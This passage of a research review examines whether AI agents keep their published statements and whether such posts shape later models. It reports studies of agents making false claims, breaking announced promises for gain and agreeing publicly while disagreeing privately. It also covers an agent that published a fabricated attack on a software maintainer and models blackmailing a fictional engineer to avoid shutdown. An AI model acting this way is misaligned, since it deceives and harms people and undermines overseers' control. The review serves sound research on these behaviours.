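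When four small open-weight models had no tools and no information about their setup, 45.9% of their replies contained an impossible promise or a false claim to have done something. They failed most often, 82% of the time, when asked to remember something for next time. A language model judged the replies. A comparison with human labels suggested that it counted too many failures, but a cautious estimate still put the overall rate at 31.5% or more. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4% of its replies, but it judged those replies itself.

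Giving the small models a suitable tool reduced the failures, but even with a memory tool, about one reply in ten falsely said that the model had saved something. An agent that publishes a promise without storing it gives readers the same false impression.

Even an agent that can keep a promise may not do so. In the vending-machine simulation, agents often promised to send each other money or products. Li and colleagues found that the agents kept only 31.5% of the promises they made in ordinary emails, but 56.9% of those in emails that contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. The pattern held for all four models that had made at least five checkable promises in each kind of email. The study doesn't establish why, but an email's honesty was clearly a poor guide to whether the agent would keep its promise. Tang and colleagues also cite research in which models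 broke public promises in games for their own gain.

An apology implies that the speaker will behave better, even without an explicit promise. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether models follow through, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologize, saw what the other had decided, and then chose its next move.

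After Claude Opus 4.8 alone had defected in a round, it cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologized and 41% if it hadn't. After both players had defected, the figures were 79% and 51%. Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often after both had defected if it had apologized (49%) than if it hadn't (94%). It also apologized almost every time the other player had taken advantage of it, but then cooperated in only about 20% of those cases.

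GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologized after defecting alone, and then cooperated at least 96% of the time. They failed to apologize so rarely that their cooperation with and without an apology could not be compared. In a further experiment, an apologizing player could take on part of the other player's penalty. After a player had defected alone, apologies with this compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not for Claude or Mistral.

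These results don't show that apologizing changed what a model did next. The models chose whether to apologize, so whatever inclined Claude to apologize may also have inclined it to cooperate. The models also hadn't made the moves they were apologizing for, because the researchers had made up the previous round. An experimenter could isolate the effect by inserting the same apology into some games at random.

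The gap between what agents say and what they do therefore varies by model as well as by situation. When Claude apologized after defecting, the apology was a fairly good sign that it would cooperate, while an apology from Mistral could be a bad sign. A reader who doesn't know which model runs an agent would have trouble telling how well its published apology predicts cooperation.

### The case of MJ Rathbun

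One agent's posts attracted wide attention in February 2026 because they attacked a person. The target, Scott Shambaugh, describes the episode in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and Shambaugh closed the request. The project required a human to be involved in any new contribution and to show that they understood it.

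The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information and published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", accusing him of rejecting its code out of prejudice and insecurity. The post ended with "I know where I stand." Shambaugh says that it left out relevant context and presented invented details as facts. This makes the post an unreliable account of the agent's own experience.

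A second post, "Two Hours of War: Fighting Open Source Gatekeeping", is also dated February 11. One of the four lessons the agent listed under "What I Learned" was that research into a contributor's history "is weaponizable". Another was "Fight back", followed by advice not to accept discrimination quietly.

These lessons resemble the misleading notes in Nakayashiki's experiment, in which models drew the wrong conclusion from a failure. The agent treated the rejection as discrimination and recommended a more aggressive response. If the agent read "Fight back" in a later session before dealing with another rejected contribution, it might take the words as an instruction. The posts could also affect other agents. Shambaugh worried that an AI system reviewing a job application from him might find the first post and accept its claims.

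The agent's identity file, SOUL.md, may have played a part. Wilson and colleagues did not let their agents edit this file, citing Shambaugh's reporting as evidence that agents with that permission can drift in personality and become hostile. An agent that can edit the file could copy a lesson from its blog into it, and the post would then directly affect its later conduct. But a file that already encouraged a combative manner could also have produced both posts.

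The operator's role matters for the same reason. On February 12, Shambaugh thought it more likely than not that nobody had told the agent to write the attack. The operator later came forward, according to the title of one of Shambaugh's follow-up posts. An operator can explain what they asked the agent to do, but their recollection can't replace saved copies of the agent's files and a log of what each session loaded.

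Even a complete history of this one agent would leave it uncertain whether the first post led to the second. The two posts agree, but both came from the same dispute on the same day. The agent could have written the second without rereading the first, because it had the same model, instructions and rejected code. The case also became known because the agent's behavior was so unusual. Agents that complained in a post and then dropped the matter would have attracted much less attention, so a collection of famous cases would exaggerate how often a hostile post leads to more hostility.

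A proper test would require running the same situation many times. Someone with the agent's files could restore them as they stood on February 12, reject another of its contributions, and repeat this with and without the two posts and any notes based on them. If the agent retaliated more often when it could read the posts, that would show they had affected its behavior.

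## Does an audience make a model keep to its word?

When an agent publishes a statement, it may write something different because it expects readers, and it may later act differently because readers have seen what it wrote. Suppose the firm's agent writes "I usually ask" in its private notes but posts "I always ask before deleting files". The audience has changed the statement. If the agent then asks before a deletion, and would not have asked had the same sentence stayed private, the audience has changed its conduct too.

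Most research on language models measures the first effect, but only the second would make publication a form of commitment. The closest tests of the second effect come from games in which players announce a move before making it.

### Announcements the models did not write

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games with three to five players. In one game, diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the person eating it, while an expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10. With five diners, switching to the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds only $1.20 to their share of the bill. Each diner gains by switching, but all five are worse off if everyone does.

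The researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual move. The model played each game once, so nobody could punish it later. On average, the models broke 56.6% of their announcements, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers also worked out who would gain from each broken announcement if the other players kept theirs. Models broke their word in 72.9% of opportunities to benefit themselves without harming the group, and in 38.4% of opportunities to gain at the group's expense. They did so less often when it would help the group at their own expense (27.7%) or help neither (19.3%).

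These figures are weak evidence of how a model treats its own word, because the researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make their own. They did this so that every model would face the same choices. In the prompt, they also told the model to maximize its payout and gave it no reason to value keeping a promise.

The average looks different beside the rate for a model that pays no attention to its announcement. The researchers assigned every possible announcement equally often. Such a model would contradict half of them in the three games with two possible moves, and five sixths in the three games with six possible moves:

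$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{5}{6}\right) = \frac{2}{3} \approx 66.7\%$$

GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% of its announcements in groups of every size, the rate expected if announcements had no effect on its moves. The rate for all nine models together was about ten percentage points lower, so announcing a move did make it somewhat more likely. But no version of the experiment described the same intention as private, so it can't show whether the audience contributed or whether having the words in the context was enough.

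A language model also read the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements. Most models usually showed little or no sign of noticing that they were breaking their word. But the prompt had asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed without mentioning it.

### Announcements the models wrote themselves

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then made its final choice while it could see both texts. The agents then saw what the others had done and rated how much to trust each player, and those ratings carried over to the next round.

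The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in the first and tenth rounds, when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a bill | 90 → 92 | 100 → 21 | 96 → 98 |
| Going to a bar that may be crowded | 46 → 43 | 39 → 27 | 100 → 99 |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 86 → 71 | 95 → 41 | 31 → 7 |
| Volunteering for a costly task | 10 → 33 | 60 → 58 | 98 → 70 |
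| Contributing to a shared pool | 97 → 5 | 100 → 8 | 89 → 90 |
| Matching others' effort | 57 → 11 | 0 → 0 | 72 → 10 |

No model was reliable or unreliable in every game. In several games agents became far more truthful over time, but the payoffs show that this often wasn't because being caught had taught them to keep their promises. In the bill-splitting game, Claude agents earned an average of $2.00 in nearly every round, which is what each diner gets when all five order the expensive dish. They became more truthful by changing their announcements to match their orders. At first they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and later they mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered it.

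GPT-5.2 did much the same in the shared-pool game. Each player starts with five tokens and can contribute any number to a pool, which grows by half before the players divide it equally. The average payoff is therefore five plus half the average contribution. By the tenth round, GPT agents had an average payoff of 5.03 tokens, so they were contributing almost nothing and honestly announcing it. Claude agents' average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so their contributions rose from nothing to about two tokens each. Their conduct improved along with their honesty, although the experiment doesn't show that the announcements caused the improvement.

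Breaking an announcement wasn't always selfish. Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish but nearly always ordered the cheap one, so they earned more than the GPT agents.

Most broken announcements already contradicted the agent's private plan when the agent made them, so they were not changes of mind. In the games with the highest rates, this was true of over 90% of broken announcements. When an announcement contradicted the plan, agents kept to the announcement in only about one case in ten across all 18 combinations of model and game. GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game was the clearest exception. It usually followed the announcement, perhaps because it had heard other players' announcements after writing its plan and had reconsidered.

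A public statement therefore did little to constrain an agent that could also read a private plan to do something else. The private plan had an unfair advantage, because it described how to earn more and the agent's instructions were to earn as much as it could. But an agent that publishes one thing and writes another in its notes is in a similar position.

### Agreeing in public and disagreeing off the record

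Other experiments study opinions instead of moves. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models. In each discussion, two agents talked for five rounds about a promotion, a political bill or the submission of a manuscript. At each turn, an agent gave a private answer and a public one that its partner would see. Only the public answer stayed in the context for later turns.

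Without added pressure, one agent's public and off-the-record decisions differed in 2.8% of turns. When the researchers gave that agent a reason to stay on good terms with its partner, such as a past favor or a future grant, the rate rose to 39.9%. Background that supported the agent's own position had no such effect, so the increase came from the pressure to agree rather than the extra text. The rate varied widely between models. After a past favor or similar history, it was 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

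Nobody told the agents to please their partners, but off the record, some cited pressure to do so. One agent said it had publicly supported a promotion to honor its sponsor's influence, though it thought the evidence was insufficient.

The result also bears on commitment. An agent that had supported the promotion in public reread that statement at every later turn. If public statements changed agents' opinions, their off-the-record answers should have moved toward their public ones, but in several models the two remained far apart through all five rounds. Models with little difference are harder to interpret, because the answers would match whether an agent never gave way or came to believe its public position.

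YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, found a similar split in larger groups. Each of 100 discussions had 20 agents, and YS gave 16 of them a private objection to some rule or custom. In public, these dissenters stayed neutral or supported the rule 64 to 94% of the time, depending on the model. Their prompts said that they wanted to fit in. When YS removed that line and the claim that most others agreed, the rates were still 52 to 92%.

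Then one participant openly voiced serious concerns. Opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of GPT-4o's discussions, but in no more than 26% for each of the other seven models. YS describes some models as "locked in" after they first conform, but the experiment doesn't show that their earlier statements kept them conforming. Their prompts still gave them reasons to conform. The measure also combined agents that had already supported the rule with agents speaking for the first time. It would be better evidence of commitment if the agents that had spoken were slower to object than those that hadn't.

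### Which changes first, the public statement or the private answer?

Researchers have to track an agent's public statements and private answers throughout a conversation to see which changes first. If the agent agrees publicly before it agrees privately, the public statement may have influenced it, but a statement made after the private answer changed can't have caused that change.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, did this with ten agents that discussed a factual question, such as where a painter was born, for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three of the agents kept insisting on the same false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the others for its answer in a separate exchange the group never saw. They repeated this with six models.

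When no agent pushed the false answer, 0.6% of the agents ended up giving it privately. One agent pushing it raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three agents pushing it, the others gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%.

Ghaffarizadeh and YS found the reverse, with agents agreeing in public and disagreeing in private. Their experiments gave an agent a position and then a social reason to hide it, while Huang and colleagues gave agents no such reason, only a claim that others kept repeating.

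Most agents in the factual discussions didn't start by agreeing aloud. Of the turns followed by a false private answer, 87.7% came from agents that had already given the false answer before the round began. Public statements in those turns therefore couldn't have caused the change. Statements in earlier rounds might have, but they had limited opportunity to do so, because each agent spoke only once per round and, in five of the six models, private acceptance reached half its final level within one round.

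There is also some evidence that private answers follow public ones. The researchers looked at agents that still held the true answer and spoke first in a round, before anyone else could influence them. After the round, 1.8% of those that had publicly corrected the false claim privately gave the false answer, compared with 27.8% of those that had endorsed it.

This is the closest the discussion experiments come to showing public commitment, but there are other explanations. An agent that was already wavering might be more likely both to endorse the claim and to accept it later. Or its endorsement might have persuaded other agents, which then persuaded it. Agents were much more likely to switch when many of their peers had already done so. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled intervention could show whether conceding in public causes the private change.

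They did test whether agents gave false answers privately just to match their own earlier messages. They returned to the saved conversations and asked each agent for its own view, with its messages either shown under its name or anonymized. The share giving the false answer was 53.1% with names and 53.9% without. Recognizing its own words made no difference at that point, though the words were still in the context. The test can't rule out that recognition had influenced the agent earlier in the conversation.

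### Being watched

An audience can also change how an agent explains itself. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung ran 84,540 trials in which an agent could take a reward at any of 20 steps or keep waiting. When agents gave in, they appealed to norms more often in public settings than in private ones. Appealing to norms may make an agent sound more principled, but it doesn't show that the agent resisted for longer.

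Visibility can make an agent more or less willing to respond at all. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) showed models forum posts that another user had challenged, told the models that other commenters either could or could not see the challenge, and measured how often the models declined to respond.

| Model | Declined when visible (%) | Declined when hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
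| Claude Opus 4.7, in the Claude Code agent program | 51.3 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, called directly | 40.5 | 35.4 |
| Codex | 17.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 23.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7 | 32.4 |

All the models with private weights declined more often when others could see the challenge, while those with public weights declined less often or at about the same rate. The public-weight models were also much smaller, so size could explain the difference as well as anything their developers did. With an audience, Claude's rate of declining was 31 points higher in one program and 5 points higher when the researchers called the model directly, so the effect of an audience depends on the surrounding software even for a single model.

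If a publishing agent behaved like the private-weight models, an audience might make it less likely to answer a reader who pointed out a contradiction. The agent could then look consistent because it avoided the subject. None of these tests measured whether the agent's public answer influenced a later decision.

### When would a reversal cost an agent anything?

People who reverse a public position may lose the trust of those who remember it. An agent faces a comparable consequence only if someone notices that its conduct contradicts an old post and responds in a way that affects the agent.

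An audience can fail to keep AI agents honest. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which AI sellers knew more than their buyers about which treatment the buyers needed. Repeated dealings did little to make sellers more honest because the buyers didn't punish dishonesty. Adding reputations had mixed effects. Among sellers that valued overall efficiency, for instance, it reduced overcharging and inadequate treatment but increased unnecessary treatment. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) notes that designers usually set reputation penalties assuming that sellers rationally pursue their own interests, and a language model that responds strongly to its prompt may not react as they expect.

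Commenters on Moltbook rarely answer people who challenge them. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit, using Reddit comments from before AI-written text was common. After someone challenged a comment, its author returned to the exchange 1.2% of the time on Moltbook and 40.9% on Reddit. The method for detecting challenges was less accurate on Moltbook, so the true difference is probably smaller, but the gap remained large after the researchers allowed for this.

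The agents' models are one reason, but another is that a reader's complaint can't deter an agent from reversing itself if the agent never loads the complaint. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 clarified or corrected itself in 40.9% of cases when it could read the challenge and 7.8% when it couldn't. The rate was 7.3% when a related comment that raised no objection replaced the challenge.

An audience is more likely to make an agent keep its word if the agent publishes under one name and reads its records. Envoy9, for example, might still see a reader's complaint about a contradiction the next day. An agent that publishes under a new name every week has much less to lose, as does one whose operator can abandon an account with a damaged reputation and start another.

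Readers can confront an agent with its old posts, which an archive alone can't do. If the office manager replies "You said you always ask" after an unapproved deletion, the agent has to deal with the contradiction. The manager might also take away its permission to delete files. Losing that permission would matter even if the agent feels no embarrassment, and it could influence the agent's next decision if a record of it reaches the agent's context.

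The operator can also keep an agent consistent. If the audience follows the agent for its distinctive manner, the operator may rewrite the identity file whenever the agent sounds unlike itself, or choose only the drafts that sound right. The agent would then remain recognizable even if it had no reluctance to change.

Even an effective reputation wouldn't necessarily make an agent do what it first said. When Shi and colleagues put one Claude agent among GPT agents in the bill-splitting game, both models began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they were still ordering the expensive dish but announcing it truthfully, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. Likewise, if readers checked the firm's agent against its posts, it might write a more accurate post, such as "I ask before deleting shared files", without changing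 what it deletes. Reputation systems that track only actions can't reveal this difference. The reputation condition in *CoopEval* (2026), for example, shows future partners an agent's past moves but no promises to compare them with.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares runs where an agent's own statement is published with runs where it stays private, while giving the agent equal access to the statement later. Without that comparison, we can't separate an effect of publicity from an effect of rereading the words.

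An experimenter would first have the firm's agent write a sentence about how it handles deletions. The program would then decide at random whether to publish the sentence or save it as a private note, because deciding earlier would let the agent adjust the wording for an expected audience. In a later session, the agent would read the same sentence in the same part of its context, with a line stating either that it had appeared on the agent's blog or that nobody else had seen it. The agent would then choose between waiting for the absent manager and clearing a backed-up folder in time for the invoices.

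Half of the agents in each group should also learn that readers will see what they do next. Existing studies have varied this kind of visibility. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tells some models that their peers will see their votes with names attached, and others that the votes are anonymous. *SODE* (2026) varies whether an agent knows that its action will be publicly observable, but its games last a single round, so they can't test the effect of an earlier public statement.

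If agents wait for permission more often whenever someone is watching, whether or not their earlier sentence was published, the present audience explains their caution. If they wait more often after publication even when nobody will see the result, publication has changed their conduct. If publication matters only when someone is watching, that would suggest the agents are avoiding a visible contradiction. A control group that never reads the sentence would show how often agents wait without it.

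If 50% of agents with a private statement waited and 60% of those with a published one did, the experiment would need about 390 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The runs should also cover many different statements, since an effect found with one sentence about deleting files might depend on its wording.

This first experiment should leave out readers' replies, because a reply gives the agent new text as well as an audience. A second experiment could add replies to some of the published statements. If only the agents that received replies became more consistent, the replies would be responsible, and publishing a statement that nobody answered would affect an agent's consistency no more than writing a private note.

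## Can published self-accounts shape later models through training?

A post can also reach a later model through training. Companies collect web pages, filter them, and train a model to predict the remaining text, a stage called pretraining. They then train the model to behave as an assistant, a stage called post-training.

A post that shaped a later model through training would influence a successor rather than make the agent that wrote it more consistent. If a later model learned from the firm's agent to ask before deleting files, every agent running on that model would ask more often, whether or not it had made the statement. Essays from Claude Opus 3's newsletter could likewise enter the training text of a later Claude without changing Opus 3's own weights.

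### A few hundred first-person replies

A model can learn more from first-person text than is written in it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten open-weight models in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from the theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy, in which a person's belief about themselves shapes their passing thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and how they cope.

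The training text contained only passing thoughts. GPT-4o answered questions about everyday situations, such as "What went through your mind?", as someone who believed they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or believed the opposite. Each of the six beliefs had about 343 replies, at most 1.2% of which contained words naming the belief.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate version of each model on each belief. They then tested it in situations that called for something other than a passing thought, such as explaining why an event had happened, and recorded which of six replies the model gave the highest probability. Before training, the models chose the reply matching each belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterward, they chose the reply matching the trained belief 31 to 41% of the time. Part of this increase came from a general shift toward positive or negative replies. But among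 replies with the same slant as the trained belief, the models chose the matching one 46 to 52% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

Behavior on unrelated tasks changed too. Models trained on the "incapable" replies answered "I don't know" to factual questions 7 to 16 percentage points more often than models trained on the "capable" ones. They hadn't lost the knowledge, since they abstained 2.7 to 5.6 times as often even on questions that both versions could get right. Models trained on the "worthless" replies were less likely to state a need of their own.

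Several other measures barely changed. The models became no more likely to go along with a user's wrong answer, and they refused 94 to 100% of harmful requests whichever belief they had learned. In two of the three models tested, accuracy on factual questions differed by at most 2.5 points between negative and positive beliefs, but in Qwen3-8B negative beliefs lowered it by up to 5.5 points. The beliefs about being lovable or unlovable had no clear behavioral effect of their own.

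Stating the belief in the prompt had much the same effect without any training. With the most effective of five prompts, choices moved 7 to 21 points toward the belief, and behavior changed in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. This comparison favors prompting, because the researchers picked the best prompt for each model after seeing the results, and some prompts described patterns that the questionnaire measured. Still, a self-description may affect an agent that rereads it, even without a new model. Training mainly makes the effect last. When the researchers removed the system prompt used in training or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, 44 to 88% of the trained shift remained.

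The format of the training text also mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they appeared as another person's thoughts, 13.8 as entries in a written thought record and 11.2 as worksheet examples. A blog post is more like a written record than the model's own turn in a conversation, so it would probably have a weaker effect per sentence. It would also be mixed with far more other text, whereas these models trained only on the sentences at this stage, repeating them up to eight times.

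### Training on a model's own reflections

GPT-4o wrote those replies, so the models weren't learning from their own words. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) had models write part of their own text for character training, a form of post-training that gives an assistant a particular manner and set of values. The researchers gave three small open-weight models 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving and poetic, each defined by about ten first-person statements.

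Each model first learned to prefer a larger model's in-character replies to its own ordinary ones. It then wrote 2,000 conversations with itself and 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a long biography of itself. Finally, it trained on all 12,000 texts.

To test how well the persona persisted, the researchers had the original model answer a question normally, then had the trained model continue after the prompt "Tell me more." A classifier predicted the persona from the continuation. Its scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 for the three models before they were trained on their own reflections, and 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 afterward.

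Before that last stage, the models more often returned to the ordinary manner of the earlier answer. Training on self-descriptions therefore made them follow the trained character more closely than before and the text in their context less closely. For the same reason, an agent that moves to a model with a strongly trained character might drift from the manner of its old posts.

The experiment didn't compare the reflections with an equal amount of in-character text from another writer, so more training on in-character text could explain the improvement. The reflections also described a persona that the researchers had just trained into the model, while a persistent agent's posts would draw on its own records.

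### How pretraining text portrays AI

The closest pretraining experiments vary how the training text portrays AI systems in general. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model trained on accounts of AI deceiving people or resisting shutdown learns to do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

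One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction passages, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. All four models then answered questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned one.

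| Training text | Questions with matching synthetic documents (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The positive documents had a much larger effect than the negative ones, and that effect extended to questions the researchers had generated no documents about. Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. With a system prompt to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of the negative documents reversed, and the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

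The models were small and chose between two written options. The results show what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what an agent does with real files.

### Whether the effect survives later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI added about 340 million tokens of them during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. One version trained on documents about well-behaved AI, another on documents about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped midtraining. OpenAI then trained all three to reason about problems such as mathematics and code.

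On questions like those in the documents, the versions still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were narrower than in the smaller models. Their average scores on simulated agent tasks didn't differ significantly. In chat tests, the versions trained on either kind of document were at least as well aligned as the version trained without them. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may have mattered more than how the AI in the documents behaved.

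Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a more lasting effect. In an earlier test, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown. The researchers concluded that the models fell back on expectations learned in pretraining, probably in part from science fiction about dangerous AI, where safety training had gaps. The researchers trained a model on stories about AI behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

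In another experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. That training targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's included no safety training, which may partly explain the different findings. Research published by Anthropic found that documents about a model's intended character improved the results of later alignment training at every scale tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

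A small amount of contrary training can undo such effects. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a scenario in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages, either by following a fairness charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers that followed the charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which both rules gave the same answer. When the rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the training assignments to favor the cheapest crew, the figure was 13%.

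Yet both versions endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation. If agents' posts had the same effect, a later model might repeat their principles without acting on them. Baines and colleagues also found that documents worked less well when they only described a rule than when they showed dispatchers applying it. A post about one deletion might therefore teach a later model more than the statement "I always ask before deleting files". Most conditions in the study had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

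### Do agents' posts feed later models?

Lewis (2026) argues in *Autoreflection* that agents already form loops through their own writing. An agent reads files that describe it, draws conclusions about its situation, and writes those conclusions into its files or onto platforms where other agents read them.

In one of Lewis's examples, AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore, brought up *isnad* on Moltbook on January 29, 2026. *Isnad* is the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars examine to judge whether a saying attributed to Muhammad is authentic. Another agent, eudaemon_0, applied the idea to checking where agents' skills and memories came from. By February 8, other agents had used the term in 4,618 posts and comments.

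Lewis points out that no major company released a new model between Moltbook's launch on January 28 and February 5, so agents that wrote accurately about the site that week must have learned about it through context, from files, instructions and one another.

The loop could extend to training, since anyone can now download an archive of the site's first twelve days. A model trained on it would have learned how earlier agents described their memory and identity before it read a new agent's files. It might then write posts in the same terms, and later models could be trained on those posts. Similarly, some models from companies other than OpenAI have wrongly called themselves ChatGPT, probably because they were trained on text that ChatGPT had written.

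However, one agent's posts would be a tiny share of the training text. An agent that posted 1,000 words a day for a year would produce about 490,000 tokens, roughly a millionth of the 500 billion that Tice and colleagues used before midtraining. Their synthetic documents for that stage totaled 5 billion tokens, about ten thousand times as many as the agent's posts.

Many agents together could have more influence. The Moltbook archive contains about 2.1 million posts and comments. If they averaged 100 tokens each, they would make up about 0.04% of the same 500 billion tokens. But if the agents' self-descriptions are as alike as Moltbook profiles, little of any one agent's character would carry over to later models.

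A small amount of text can still shape a model if it is added late in training. When models were tested after post-training, adding 500 million tokens of positive documents at the end of pretraining had worked almost as well as spreading ten times as many throughout. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples was enough to change the models that Wu and Baines and their colleagues used. A company that selected an agent's posts for a late stage of training could therefore give them far more influence than they would have in a general collection of web pages.

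Filtering could also keep most of an agent's posts out of the training data. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used to remove discussion of AI flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, and it would probably catch a blog in which an agent constantly discusses being an AI. Judging by that figure, unfiltered posts would have to compete with a large amount of other writing about AI, including stories about hostile machines.

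Later character training could override much of what remained. The three models in Maiya and colleagues' experiment started with quite different preferences among about 150 traits, but training them on the same persona raised the average correlation between their rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. A company could also use character training to pass on self-descriptions, by training a new model on an earlier one's reflections.

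Even a model that learns from a post may not apply what it learns to itself. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude, and the models then gave different answers about what "Claude" believed and what "you" believed. A later model might similarly learn that Envoy9 values candor without becoming more candid.

### Tracing an effect to one agent

If a future model asks before deleting files, that won't show that it learned to do so from the firm's agent, because the habit could also come from human writing, safety training or another agent that copied the post. Ideas quickly lose their attribution online. Of the 4,618 items that used the term *isnad*, 69% named neither agent involved in spreading it. Another 1,431 mentioned eudaemon_0, and only 34 mentioned AI-Noon, which had introduced the idea.

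Researchers would first need the developer's records to confirm that the agent's posts were in the training text. The best evidence would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with the agent's posts and one with similar posts by other agents in their place. Researchers would also have to remove copies and quotations of the original agent's posts from the second model's training text. After post-training, they would test both models without web access or any of the agent's files, in situations that the posts didn't describe.

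If the model trained on the posts by the firm's agent asked before deletions more often than the other model, the posts would be the likely cause. Running each model under the agent's name and under a different name would show whether the posts had changed the trained model's general conduct or only taught it to imitate that agent.

Such a test would be expensive, since each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. The effect of one blog could also be too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Researchers could repeat the posts thousands of times to make an effect easier to detect, but this would show what the posts can do when heavily repeated rather than what they did in the original model.

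Data attribution methods, which estimate how much individual training examples contributed to a model's behavior, might make retraining unnecessary. Tice and colleagues propose using them to find which pretraining text most affects alignment, and have released their models for such research.

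## Can the hold of past statements be loosened or strengthened?

An operator has little control over what a future model learns from a blog, but can choose what the current agent reads before it acts and tell it how to treat old posts. The right choice depends partly on whether the operator worries more about an agent that gives way too easily or one that nobody can correct.

### The case for a binding record

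If the firm's agent keeps to what it has published, the office manager knows what to expect and can point to the post when the agent falls short. The agent can also rely on the post when a colleague pushes it to skip a step, which could be useful because models often abandon a good answer as soon as someone objects.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, adds an argument about oversight. A persistent agent can change through its self-description, its memory or, in some designs, its weights. People can read a self-description, compare it with the previous version and restore the old one. They can read a memory store too, but can't easily tell how strongly each note will affect the next decision. Tallam expresses the difficulty of supervising each part as a score:

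$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1-r)}{o + 0.05}$$

Here μ is how often the part changes, *c* is how strongly it affects the agent's behavior, *r* is how easily people can reverse a change, and *o* is how easily they can observe one. Self-description scores 0.02 and memory 0.61. Tallam chose the inputs to illustrate the argument, so the scores aren't measurements.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* and propose protecting a set of core facts. In their design, which they haven't tested, a gate would reject any new memory that contradicts one of these facts. This should stop an agent from gradually talking itself out of an important rule.

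### The case against

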